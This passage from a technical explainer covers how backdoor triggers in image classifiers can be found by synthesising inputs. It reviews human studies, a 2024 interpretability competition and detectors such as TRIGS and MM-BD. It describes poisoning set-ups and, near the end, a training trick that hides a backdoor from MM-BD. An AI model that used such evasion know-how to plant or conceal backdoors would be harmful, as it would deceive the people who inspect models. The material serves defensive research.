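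The pixel limit also changes the scores. If the same class part of 4 is spread evenly over the image, and the same trigger part of 3 over the 27 patch values, each class weight is about 0.07 in size and each trigger weight about 0.58. The best image then raises the logit by about 118 compared with a plain grey image, and the patch accounts for only 8 of that. The clean class, with a class part of 5, reaches 139. The two classes tied under the norm limit, but here the target class scores well below the clean one because the pixel limit favours patterns that cover many pixels.

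If a trigger covers the whole image, a trigger part of 3 spread over all 3,072 values gives weights of about 0.05, which are smaller than the class weights of 0.07 everywhere. The trigger then never changes the sign of a weight, and the synthesised image is identical to the one for an unpoisoned class. Real weights vary in size, so some of the trigger would show where the class weights are small. Under the norm limit, the same trigger would make up 0.6 of the image.

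Stopping early should make a patch easier to see. Gradient ascent changes each value in proportion to its weight, so in this example the patch values move eight times as fast as the rest. If the search starts from plain grey, the surroundings have reached only about an eighth of full contrast when the patch reaches full contrast. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) seeks the largest possible margin rather than a clear picture, so it continues the search until the objective hardly changes between steps. It starts from 30 random images and keeps the result with the largest margin. In a linear classifier, the surroundings would have reached full contrast long before the search stopped.

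### Do few poisoned images mean a weak trigger?

Yang and colleagues suggest that when the poisoning rate is low but still high enough for a working backdoor, the trigger's signal may be too weak for a detector to notice. In the worked example, this would mean a trigger part closer to 0.5 than to 3. However, a backdoor that works reliably can't be arbitrarily weak. Suppose that an attacker adds a trigger $v$, now at its actual size, to an image $x$ of the source class $s$, and that a linear classifier assigns the result to $t$. Then

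$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \;>\; (w_s - w_t)\cdot x$$

The right-hand side is the source class's lead over the target class on the clean image. The left-hand side is the shift caused by the trigger, which is the same for every image. To divert 90% of the source images, the shift must exceed the lead in 90% of them. The poisoning rate does not appear in the formula. So if backdoors trained with 50 and 5,000 poisoned images work equally often, and the clean images have the same leads in both networks, both triggers must cause at least the same minimum shift.

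Wang and colleagues give a version of this argument for the training images. If the trained classifier has a margin of at least $\tau$ on every training image, including the poisoned ones, the trigger must shift the difference between the two logits by at least $2\tau$. The first $\tau$ cancels the source class's lead, and the second gives the target class an equal lead. Both versions are deductions about linear classifiers, not measurements of real networks.

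Peinemann and colleagues prove that the number of poisoned images can in principle be as low as one. Their linear classifier minimises the sum of two penalties, one on large weights and one on training samples that score below 1 for their label, with a constant $C$ that sets the importance of the samples. If clean images don't use the trigger's direction, a single poisoned sample is enough when its norm $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$. The size of the training set makes no difference. Extending the calculation to $m$ copies of the sample shows how the number of poisoned images affects the weight $a$ in the trigger's direction:

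$$a = \min\!\left(mCr,\ \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

With $C = 0.01$ and $r = 2$, for example, the trigger's weight rises with each copy of the poisoned sample until there are 25, then stays at 0.5. With ten copies, the weight is 0.2, but the poisoned sample also scores only 0.4 instead of 1. Below 25 copies, using fewer poisoned images therefore reduces the trigger's weight and also weakens the backdoor. The softmax training used for most networks has no such cut-off. In a similar calculation, the trigger's weight keeps growing after the backdoor works, roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

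A small experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this. They trained networks with three hidden layers on points in a plane, with three classes of 500 training points each, and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. The target class had an unusually large maximum margin in both cases, and it stood out more from the other classes with 100 poisoned points. Cinà and colleagues found that, in higher dimensions, the poisoning rate can determine whether a backdoor works reliably. They further trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on photographs of ten classes, with a patterned trigger spread over the poisoned images. After ten passes through the data, the trigger worked on 42% of test images at a poisoning rate of 5% and on 88% at 15%.

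The minimum shift does not guarantee a prominent trigger in the synthesised image. The patch in the pixel-limit example raised the logit by about 8, which could divert any image on which the source class leads by less than 8. But the patch contributed only 7% of the best target-class image's score of 118. Synthesis exaggerates class features far beyond their level in any photograph, so a trigger that easily outweighs the features of a real stop sign can still be a minor part of the synthesised image. Wang and colleagues' argument sets a lower limit on the target class's largest margin but no upper limit on the margins of clean classes.

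The size of the trigger also matters. A trigger of norm $\|v\|$ that causes a shift $\Delta$ needs a weight of at least $\Delta/\|v\|$ in its own direction, so a faint trigger needs more weight than a strong one to cause the same shift. The chessboard that brightens every second pixel by 3/255 has a norm of about 0.46, while a 3-by-3 patch that changes its 27 values by 0.4 has a norm of about 2.1, so the chessboard needs about 4.5 times as much weight. In a linear classifier with a limit on the norm, the trigger that is harder to see in a poisoned photograph should therefore be more prominent in the synthesised image, unless another prior removes it.

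Yang and colleagues may still be right about low poisoning rates. They used the lowest rate that gave an attack success rate of about 90%, which should keep the trigger close to the minimum strength. Training on more poisoned images can make the trigger much stronger than the minimum.

### Where deep networks depart from the linear case

When the image's norm or pixel values are limited, a linear classifier has a single highest-scoring image, and gradient ascent finds it from any starting point. A deep network's logit has many local maxima, so the trigger and the class features may lead to different ones. In a dirty-label attack, the training images labelled as the target class contain either genuine class features or the trigger, almost never both. The network therefore isn't trained to score the combination, and the highest-scoring image may not contain both. One run might produce a speed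 limit sign (the class) and another a yellow square (the trigger). In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images contain both the trigger and the target class's features, so a mixture is more likely.

**Saturation.** In a linear classifier, a trigger adds the same amount to the logit with or without class features in the image. A deep network may respond much less to the trigger once class features have raised the score. In a standard vision transformer, for example, a normalisation step rescales the internal features to a roughly fixed length before the last layer. This caps the logit, so the more the class features raise it, the less the trigger can add. If the search finds the class features first, the slope towards the trigger may become too small for the trigger to appear.

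**Lower scores for other classes.** When a linear softmax classifier trains on an image $x$, the weights of class $k$ change in proportion to $(y_k - p_k)\,x$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. These changes add up to zero across the classes. If a stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit" but the classifier still predicts "stop", each training step therefore adds about as much of the sticker to the "speed limit" weights as it subtracts from the "stop" weights. In an all-to-one attack with nine source classes, the subtraction is divided among nine weight vectors, so most of the shift toward the target class comes from the increase in its own logit.

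In deep networks, a trigger can work more by lowering the other classes' scores than by raising the target's. Wang and colleagues maximised the "deer" logit in two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a one-pixel backdoor that leads to "deer". The other classes' logits were much lower in the backdoored network, although the objective didn't reward lowering them. They consider this suppression more important than the rise in the target's logit, but they illustrate it with only one backdoored network, so it's unclear how general it is. If a trigger worked entirely by suppression, including it in the image would improve the search's objective only if that objective was the margin.

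**Dependence on the rest of the image.** An additive trigger shifts a linear classifier's logits by the same amount on every image, so Cinà and colleagues needed a different trigger for each class to turn 7s into 1s and 1s into 7s. This constant shift also means that a one-to-one backdoor should often work on other classes, because the target class's weights contain part of the trigger whatever the image is. The patch backdoor of Yang and colleagues fits this, as it worked on 54% of images from classes other than the source. Two of their other one-to-one backdoors do not fit. WaNet's image warp worked on 91% of source images but only 3.6% of images from other classes, and a trigger that reduces the number of colour shades worked on 100% and 2.5%, respectively.

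These triggers seem to need something from the source class to work. A search that starts from random pixels has no source-class image to work on, so the gradient towards the trigger may be close to zero. An attacker can also create this dependence deliberately. Yang and colleagues added correctly labelled triggered images to the training data, which reduced a one-pixel trigger's success on other classes from 36% to 4%. WaNet has a training mode that teaches the network to ignore the warp when noise accompanies it. A search would then have to find the warp almost exactly, because near misses would not improve its score.

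Yang and colleagues measured how closely images resemble the target class in a late layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, counting only the features that the network uses to recognise that class. In the network with the patch backdoor, genuine members of the target class had an average similarity of 0.56 to each other. Source-class images had a similarity to the target class of 0.39 without the patch and 0.32 with it. The patch changes the label without making the image more like the target class. This is close to the linear picture, in which the class's own features and the trigger are separate parts.

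By contrast, the trigger that varies with the image raises the similarity from 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.74 among genuine members. The colour-reducing trigger raises it from 0.26 to 0.63, compared with 0.73. With these attacks, the network processes a triggered image partly as if it contained the target class's features, so there may be no separate trigger to recover. Wang and colleagues point out that triggers which vary from image to image can still share features inside the network, and argue that this is enough to produce an unusually large margin. In that case, an image could reach a suspiciously high score without containing anything a person would recognise as a trigger.

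## Can people recognise a trigger in synthesised images?

People can often recognise a patch or object trigger in synthesised images but almost never a style trigger, and their success depends heavily on how the images are made. The main evidence comes from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which planted backdoors with triggers that most people could name, such as a smiley face or a fork. It then synthesised images from the network in nine ways and asked 1,000 people which trigger the images resembled.

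### Twelve backdoors in one network

The researchers started with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it for two more passes over the data, which they had poisoned with 12 triggers of three kinds. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

- The patches were a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, pasted into 1 in 3,000 images. The researchers varied the colours, added noise, chose a random position each time and blurred the edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp border.
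- The styles were jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain. An algorithm redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the chosen style.
- The objects were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. A detector found photographs that already contained the object, and the researchers relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images for each trigger.

The researchers chose the target classes at random, so a fork triggers the label "cicada" and a smiley face triggers "bullfrog". Roughly 850 of ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images are relabelled for each object trigger, compared with about 1,300 genuine images in an average class.

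Half of the patches and styles are all-to-one backdoors, and the other half are one-to-one. The green star, for example, is meant to make the classifier mistake only wallets for orangutans. For each poisoned image used for a one-to-one backdoor, the training data also included a correctly labelled image of another class with the trigger, as in some of the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Attack success rates were 82% to 100% for the patches and styles, but only 31% to 43% for the objects.

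### Whole images and patches

Four of the nine methods produce a whole image. Two of them maximise the logit of the target class, one with a Fourier parameterisation and one with a CPPN. These are the only two that synthesise an input for a class. The other two use the same parameterisations to maximise single neurons in the layer before the logits.

The remaining five methods search for something that changes the label of real photographs, usually a patch to paste onto them. TABOR looks for a small region and a pattern to fill it. The adversarial patch method starts from a square of random pixels and adjusts them directly, with a total variation penalty. Robust feature-level adversaries are similar, but an image generator draws the patch. The generator is BigGAN, which can draw realistic images of the ImageNet classes. The procedure is as follows:

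1. Draw a patch with the generator, after adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the values inside its layers.
2. Transform the patch at random and paste it at random positions onto a batch of photographs.
3. Follow the gradient back through the suspect network and the generator, adjust $\delta$ to raise the probability of the target class, and go back to step 1.

In symbols, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[-\log p_t\big(x \oplus \tau(G_\delta)\big)\big] + \lambda R(G_\delta)$$

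where $x$ is a photograph, $G_\delta$ is the patch, $\tau$ is the random transformation and position, $\oplus$ stands for pasting, and $R$ is a penalty on the patch. Each run gives one patch. The researchers also introduced a variant that adjusts the generator's weights instead of $\delta$, so that it learns to draw many different patches that all lead to the target class.

Their second new method, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), ends with real pictures, because synthetic patches are often hard for people to describe:

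1. Make ten synthetic patches as above.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 real pictures through the suspect network, and record the activity of its second-to-last layer.
3. Give less weight to neurons whose activity varies widely among the synthetic patches.
4. Choose the 300 real pictures whose activity is most similar to that of a synthetic patch, leaving out any picture for which the network ranks the target class among its ten best guesses.
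5. Paste each of the 300 onto 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class most.

A patch must change the classifier's output despite the content of a real photograph, as a trigger does in an attack. It also has little room for the class features that can fill a whole synthesised image, so this should favour a trigger that works at a small size. The patch methods had another advantage in this experiment because, for triggers that need a source class, the researchers pasted the patches onto photographs of that class. An inspector would not know which class to use.

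### What people recognised

Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that did best on the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

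| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Target logit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
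| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall. But for patches, CPPN images of the target class worked better than any other single method, including the one that did best overall. With these images, 97% of people recognised the smiley face, 75% the clownfish and 73% the green star. The green star is meant to work only on images of wallets, so a trigger that needs a source class can still appear in an image synthesised without one. But only 1% recognised the strawberry, whose source class is the red wolf.

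People shown Fourier images of the same logit in the same network did no better than guessing when asked to identify the trigger. The CPPN images showed several of the triggers, so the logit depended on them, and the failure must lie with the Fourier parameterisation or the search. An inspector who used only Fourier images would have missed backdoors that were visible with a CPPN.

A trigger's attack success rate did not reliably predict how visible it would be in the synthesised images. Object triggers worked least often, but people recognised them most often in images from the three methods that use a generator. The elephant-skin style worked on every test image, but at most 43% of people recognised it.

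Results for a single trigger could also vary widely between closely related methods. With the original robust feature-level adversaries, 98% of people recognised the fork and 10% recognised the strawberry. With the retrained generator, 1% recognised the fork and 69% the strawberry. For every patch and object, at least one method let 69% or more of people choose correctly. However, an inspector wouldn't know which method to trust, and seeing the images from every method helped very little. The group that saw all nine sets recognised the donut 45% of the time, while 86% recognised it from the retrained generator's images alone.

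No method recovered the styles. The patch methods' failure is not surprising, because a small patch can hold only a sample of a texture, and the network had learned to respond to whole images in that texture. But CPPN images, which filled the whole picture, did even worse. TABOR has the highest average for styles, largely because 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans, although its images looked essentially like random noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

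A low score can also mean that the images misled people. None of the 100 people who saw the CPPN images for the elephant-skin backdoor chose elephant skin. If they had guessed at random, the chance of this would have been about one in 600,000.

### Why inner neurons were less helpful

With CPPN images, people chose correctly 24% of the time when the images were synthesised for inner neurons and 37% of the time when they were synthesised for the target logit. Trying inner neurons was reasonable because, if the network has a neuron that detects the trigger, an image synthesised for that neuron should show the trigger without the class features. To find such neurons, the researchers ran clean validation images through the network, doubled the activity of each neuron in turn, and picked the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target logit most on average.

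The researchers give two likely reasons. First, a network usually recognises a feature through a pattern of activity across several neurons, so perhaps no single neuron represents the trigger. Second, images of ten different neurons show many things unrelated to the backdoor. The selection procedure may also have contributed. A neuron that responds only to a smiley face has zero activation on clean images, and doubling zero changes nothing, so the procedure would miss the neuron an inspector is looking for. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their road-sign networks, but they had images with the sticker to help find them.

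### Could software look at the images instead?

Showing images to hundreds of people is expensive, so the researchers gave the same multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text or another picture. CLIP was a poor substitute for people. It did best on Fourier images of the target class, giving the correct option an average confidence of 21%, and worst on the original robust feature-level adversaries, at 6%. People had done best on those adversaries and joint worst on the Fourier images.

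### The SaTML 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a public contest to find the triggers in the same network. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers offered $4,000 for a new method whose images or captions helped people to beat the 49% that all nine methods had reached together. They also challenged entrants to name four secret object triggers in the network, for which they had published only the target classes. These were the five sets of guesses:

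| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and others | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

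Some of the wrong guesses look like features of the target class. Boxing gloves go with a punching bag, and a barrel is shaped like a drum. Nguyen used SNAFUE, which is designed to exclude pictures of the target class, but its filter cannot catch everything. When its inventors searched for patches that would make a classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, the method returned African elephants.

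Tagade and Rumbelow's entry is the closest to basic input synthesis. They optimised pixels directly under random transformations and weak penalties, and added a term that rewards variety among several images. They found that maximising the logit tended to hide triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class, as expected from the linear case when the trigger has a small share of the weights. They therefore replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. The problem was still visible in their images. The entry came fourth of four in the contest to help people recognise triggers, although they guessed three of the secret triggers themselves.

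Yun and others won the contest with a modified version of the retrained generator and set a new record on the 12 original triggers. They penalised patches that resembled the target class and compared the suspect network's predictions with a clean network's. Moore and others, who came second, also penalised resemblance to the target class, then had CLIP describe the patch and a diffusion model redraw it from the description. This gave the most realistic pictures in the contest, but if the description was wrong, the diffusion model could draw a convincing picture of the wrong object. Nicolson ranked words instead of synthesising images, scoring each word by how strongly the corresponding concept affected the target class in the suspect network compared with a clean one.

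Both entries that guessed all four triggers therefore relied on a clean network for comparison. Anyone can download a clean ImageNet network, but someone inspecting a classifier trained on private data may not have a clean network to compare it with. Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find patch and object triggers, but still not style triggers.

### Very small triggers

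The patches in these experiments cover 8% of the image. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, recovered much smaller triggers from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Instead of inventing pixels, their method selects them from an existing picture, called the canvas. A mask $m$ determines how much of the canvas $x_c$ covers a photograph $x_n$ of another class:

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1-m) * x_n$$

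Gradient descent adjusts the mask over many photographs to minimise

$$-\log p_t(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\,\|m\|_1$$

where $n$ is the size of the image. The first term rewards photographs that the network assigns to the target class, and the second keeps the mask small. At the end, the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of the mask, or about ten pixels.

They tried this on backdoored networks that classify images with a small patch as "airplane". When the network had trained on unaltered images, the selected pixels closely matched the true trigger in shape and position. When training had included random shifts, crops and flips, the trigger was still recognisable, but its shape and position changed. The colours come from the canvas, so the method shows a trigger's position better than its colour. Zhao and colleagues judged the likeness themselves, already knowing the trigger,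 and did not test whether anyone else could recognise it.

They also measured how well such patterns work on clean networks. A pattern's predictive power is the rate at which it sends images of other classes to the target class, divided by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.03 for patterns covering 1% of the image (about ten pixels), 0.59 at 5% and 0.88 at 10%. For 50 ImageNet classes, it was zero at 1% and 0.70 at 5%. A backdoor is therefore likely if ten pixels can reliably force a class. But a patch as large as those in the human study could also work on a clean network, so an inspector would have to judge it by what it shows.

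Recognising a trigger is difficult because ordinary networks also make strange associations. SNAFUE's inventors used it to test a ResNet-18 on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confuses. For all but one pair, they found at least one real picture that, used as a patch, changed the network's label for at least one photograph from one class to the other. A picture of a cat, for example, could make the network label a photocopier as a printer. An inspector who saw a cat in images synthesised for "printer" could easily mistake it for a planted trigger.

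### What multiple choice hides

In the human study, people only had to choose which of eight options looked most like the images. If a share $r$ of them recognise the trigger and the rest guess at random, the expected score is $r + (1-r)/8$. The best single method scored 47%, which would make $r$ about 39%. But people don't guess at random, as the jellybean example showed, so even 39% may overstate the share who recognised the trigger.

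An inspector has no list of options and must describe what is in the image. The entry by Moore and others gives some idea of how well this might work, because their software wrote captions without a list. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork backdoor mentions a fork on a plate, the donut caption mentions three donuts in a bag, and the sandwich caption describes a hamburger. The apple caption is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", which would not lead anyone to guess that the trigger was an apple.

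The inspector also doesn't know the target class. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so at ten images per class the inspector would have to look through 10,000 images. Suppose the network has one backdoor, and the inspector notices the trigger 47% of the time but also finds something suspicious in 5% of the clean classes. The inspector would then flag about 50 clean classes, with or without the target class. The 5% is only an illustration, because the survey included no images of clean classes and so could not measure false alarms.

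An inspector does have one advantage, though, over the people in the survey, who only had to say what the images resembled. The inspector knows which class each image is for and can notice that a smiley face has nothing to do with bullfrogs. This works best when the trigger and the target class are unrelated, as they usually are when someone picks the class at random. But an attacker can choose a trigger that fits the target class. Any network trained on ImageNet is likely to associate forks with food, so a fork in an image synthesised for a food class would probably not look suspicious.

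## Can software detect a backdoor from synthesised inputs?

Software can flag many backdoored networks from synthesised inputs, but its success varies widely between collections of networks, and it often flags a network without producing a picture of the trigger. Its advantages over a person are that it can compare the images of every class without tiring and can use numbers the images don't show, such as the score each image reached.

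Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Training a second network to read the images

TRIGS, the detector of Hussein and colleagues, replaces the human viewer with a second network. For each class $c$ of the suspect network, it synthesises one image that maximises the logit and one that minimises it:

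$$x_c^{+} = \arg\max_x \big[g_c(x) - R(x)\big], \qquad x_c^{-} = \arg\min_x \big[g_c(x) + R(x)\big]$$

$R$ stands for the L2 and total variation penalties. Each search starts from a random image and takes 200 steps. A CIFAR-10 network has ten classes, so it yields 20 images, which TRIGS stacks into a "signature" of the network. The second network, a ResNeXt-50, learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by training on the signatures of known examples of both.

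An ImageNet classifier yields 2,000 images, which is a very large input for the second network. TRIGS can shrink the signature by replacing the images with statistics. At each pixel position, it computes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and three quartiles of the values across the images, along with four counts that show how the values are distributed. It does this for the maximised images, the minimised images and both together, which gives 33 numbers per pixel position, however many classes there are.

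Hussein and colleagues tested TRIGS on three collections of networks. Two were already public: small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and others trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In both, half of the 20 triggers appeared only in the networks used to train the detector and the other half only in the test networks. The researchers made the third collection themselves, from 1,200 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Half of these were backdoored, each with its own random patch of 32 by 32 pixels, placed at random positions in 1% of the training images. Each test set contained 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks. These are the AUCs:

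| What the second network sees | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised images | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Minimised images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics of both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The method in the first row is the closest to basic input synthesis. On CIFAR-10, it did only a little better than guessing, even though the second network was trained on 1,000 labelled examples. The minimised images did much better there. Their lead on the transformers is less certain, because the researchers trained the second network only three times on those images and the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs.

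Two features of the test made detection easier than it would be in practice. All the CIFAR-10 triggers were in the corners of the image, so the second network could learn to detect marks there. All 1,200 transformers started from the same downloaded network and were trained for only one more pass over the data, so they probably resembled each other far more than unrelated networks do, which should make a backdoor easier to spot.

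TRIGS also needs labelled networks, which an inspector may have to train. Hussein and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet to test how much data and how many networks this takes. They gave the attacker half of the training data and the inspector a separate 4% to 10%. An inspector with 6% could train a very good detector if the training networks had the same design as the suspect one. With a different design, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. Cutting the number of training networks from 1,000 to 250 did little harm, but 100 were too few.

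### Why suppressing a class shows the trigger

Hussein and colleagues suggest a reason why a trigger shows up better in images synthesised to minimise a class's logit than in those that maximise it. In a backdoored road-sign network, adding the sticker may be the easiest way to lower the "stop" logit, because the network has learned that a sticker means the sign is not a stop sign. With an all-to-one backdoor and ten classes, the same applies to all nine non-target classes. Nine of the ten minimised images may therefore contain the trigger, while there is reason to expect it in only one maximised image, the target class's.

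This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear classifier would show no difference. If the search starts from plain grey, a linear classifier's minimised image is the photographic negative of its maximised one, so the two contain the same information. The advantage must come from the non-linear layers.

One likely cause is that in many networks a neuron's activity can't fall below zero. When the search maximises "stop", it can remove any trace of a sticker, but it gains nothing more once the neurons that detect stickers reach zero, so the image just lacks a sticker. When the search minimises "stop", it can keep strengthening the sticker for as long as the penalties allow. Removing the features of real stop signs also stops helping once they are gone, so the search has to add something that counts against "stop". The trigger then has less competition from class features than it has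 in a maximised image of the target class.

Hussein and colleagues did not test these explanations, but their results fit the CIFAR-10 example in which a one-pixel backdoor lowered the logits of the other classes. If a trigger worked only by raising the target's logit, the minimised images would not be expected to contain it. In the example signature that the researchers printed, the trigger is visible in the corners of the minimised images. The human study of the 12 ImageNet backdoors used no minimised images, so it's unknown whether they would have helped people recognise more triggers.

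### Using only the height of the maximum

The MM-BD detector of Wang and colleagues needs no other networks and no images. For each class $c$, it searches for the largest margin that any image can reach, $r_c$, then checks whether one class has a much larger $r_c$ than the rest. The researchers expect this to be the target class because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas ordinary class features vary, as photographs of birds do in species, angle and lighting. They argue that the network overfits to the trigger, which then raises the target's logit and lowers the others far more than ordinary features do. However, they note that a clean network may overfit to a class in the same way if all the genuine images of that class look very much alike.

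Suppose that a ten-class network has the largest margins 21, 22, 26, 28, 31, 36, 38, 41, 45 and 70. MM-BD would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside the largest value, $r_{\max} = 70$.
2. Fit a probability distribution $H_0$ to the other nine. The researchers use a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. The nine margins have a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 8, and so does the fitted distribution.
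3. Find the probability that a single value from this distribution is below 70. It is about 0.99988.
4. Calculate $p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the probability that the largest of nine such values would be at least 70. Here $p = 1 - 0.99988^9$, or about 0.001.
5. Flag the network if $p$ is below 0.05, and name the class with the largest margin as the target.

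A $p$ of 0.001 is well below the threshold, so MM-BD would flag this network. If the tenth margin were 50 instead of 70, $p$ would be about 0.18 and the network would pass, even though that margin would still be the largest of the ten. The tenth margin must be above about 56 for MM-BD to flag the network.

The power of $K-1$ makes the test stricter as the number of classes grows, because the largest of many ordinary values can be quite large by chance. With ten classes, $r_{\max}$ must be so high that an ordinary class would exceed it about once in 176 times, and with 1,000 classes, about once in 19,500 times.

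The search has no penalties to make the image look natural, and the test never uses the image, so the method can detect a backdoor whose trigger nobody could see. Wang and colleagues tried it on a faint chessboard pattern, which most image priors would remove, and found the backdoor in about 90% of CIFAR-10 networks. An inspector would learn that the network is suspect and which class to distrust, but not what the trigger looks like.

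### How reliable is the margin test?

Wang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each combination of trigger and source classes. They counted a detection only if MM-BD also named the right target class.

| Trigger | Detected with one source class | Detected with nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 87% | 90% |
| One altered pixel | 83% | 100% |
| Small patch, as in BadNets | 90% | 100% |
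| Patch of a single colour | 77% | 100% |
| Blended noisy patch | 87% | 100% |

They also found 90% to 100% of the backdoors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 73% to 100% on a set of German road signs. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected the image warp in all ten networks and the trigger that varies with the image in eight of ten. For clean-label attacks, detection depended on how well the backdoor worked. MM-BD detected the backdoor in all ten networks when the attack success rate was 94%, in six when it was 65% and in one when it was 11%. None of these attacks used the lowest poisoning rate that still works, which would have made them harder to detect.

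A threshold of 0.05 should give false alarms on 5% of clean networks, but MM-BD flagged four of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks. Wang and colleagues blame the small number of classes, since nine margins are too few to fit a distribution accurately. Setting aside the largest margin also contributes, because it makes the distribution fitted to a clean network slightly too narrow. A threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the average detection rate from 91% to 82%. MM-BD gave no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes.

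A clean network can also have a large margin. MM-BD flagged clean networks when one class had far more training images than the others, but not when the imbalance was moderate. The researchers also trained a clean network with an extra term in its objective that rewarded a large margin for "truck". This network classified photographs about as accurately as an ordinary one, but MM-BD flagged it with a $p$ of about one in 80 billion.

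An attacker who controls the training can use the opposite trick. Wang and colleagues continued training a backdoored network with a penalty on the target class's largest margin and a reward for large margins in the other classes. The resulting network was 89% accurate on clean images, its backdoor worked 96% of the time, and MM-BD gave it a $p$ of 0.34. The attack is slow because every training step requires a search for the largest margin of every class. One pass over the data took almost 11 hours, whereas all of ordinary training took 35 minutes. An attacker who can only add poisoned images to a data set can't use this method.

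MM-BD also compares classes with each other, so if every class is the target of its own backdoor, it has no clean class to compare them against. The margins still differ from those of clean networks, but the inspector would need some clean networks to see the difference.

Hussein and colleagues obtained mixed results when they ran MM-BD on their three collections. Its AUC was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.59 on the ImageNet transformers. They found that the default 300 steps were too few for the search to finish, so they let it run until the margin stopped rising. They suspect that a transformer's target class may not have an unusually large margin, which is plausible because normalisation caps a transformer's logits. The number of classes may also matter, since the target has to stand out from 999 others.

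Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, report much worse results. They tested MM-BD on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks of many designs, after retuning its threshold for each design and data set. It detected the backdoor and identified the right target class in 35% of the backdoored networks, and flagged 19% of the clean ones. In a separate test on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with patch triggers, it detected 25%. Wang and colleagues had detected 90% or more of their networks with BadNets patches, using the same design and data and a similar kind of trigger.

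The reason for this gap is unclear. The size of a network's margins depends on how it was trained, so differences in the length or speed of training may explain part of it. Yu, Yin and colleagues were also promoting a rival detector, and researchers tend to put less effort into getting good results from a competitor's method. Even so, the high detection rates in the original paper don't hold for every collection of networks.

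### What noise images become when neurons are driven up

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier detector that combines a score with a picture. It starts with an image of random noise. A mask $m$ controls how much of that image a second picture, $\delta$, covers, as in the small-trigger experiments of Zhao and colleagues, but here the search also generates $\delta$.

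The search does not aim at any class. It tries to make the neurons in the layer before the logits as active as possible while it keeps the mask small:

$$\max_{m,\,\delta,\,w}\; \sum_i w_i\, r_i(\hat{x}) - \lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the partly covered image, $r_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and the weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The search also adjusts the weights, so it can concentrate on the neurons it can excite most. The researchers expect these to be the neurons that detect the trigger, because earlier work found unusually high activity in some neurons of backdoored networks.

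The detector repeats this for $N$ noise images and measures how much the logit of each class has risen on average:

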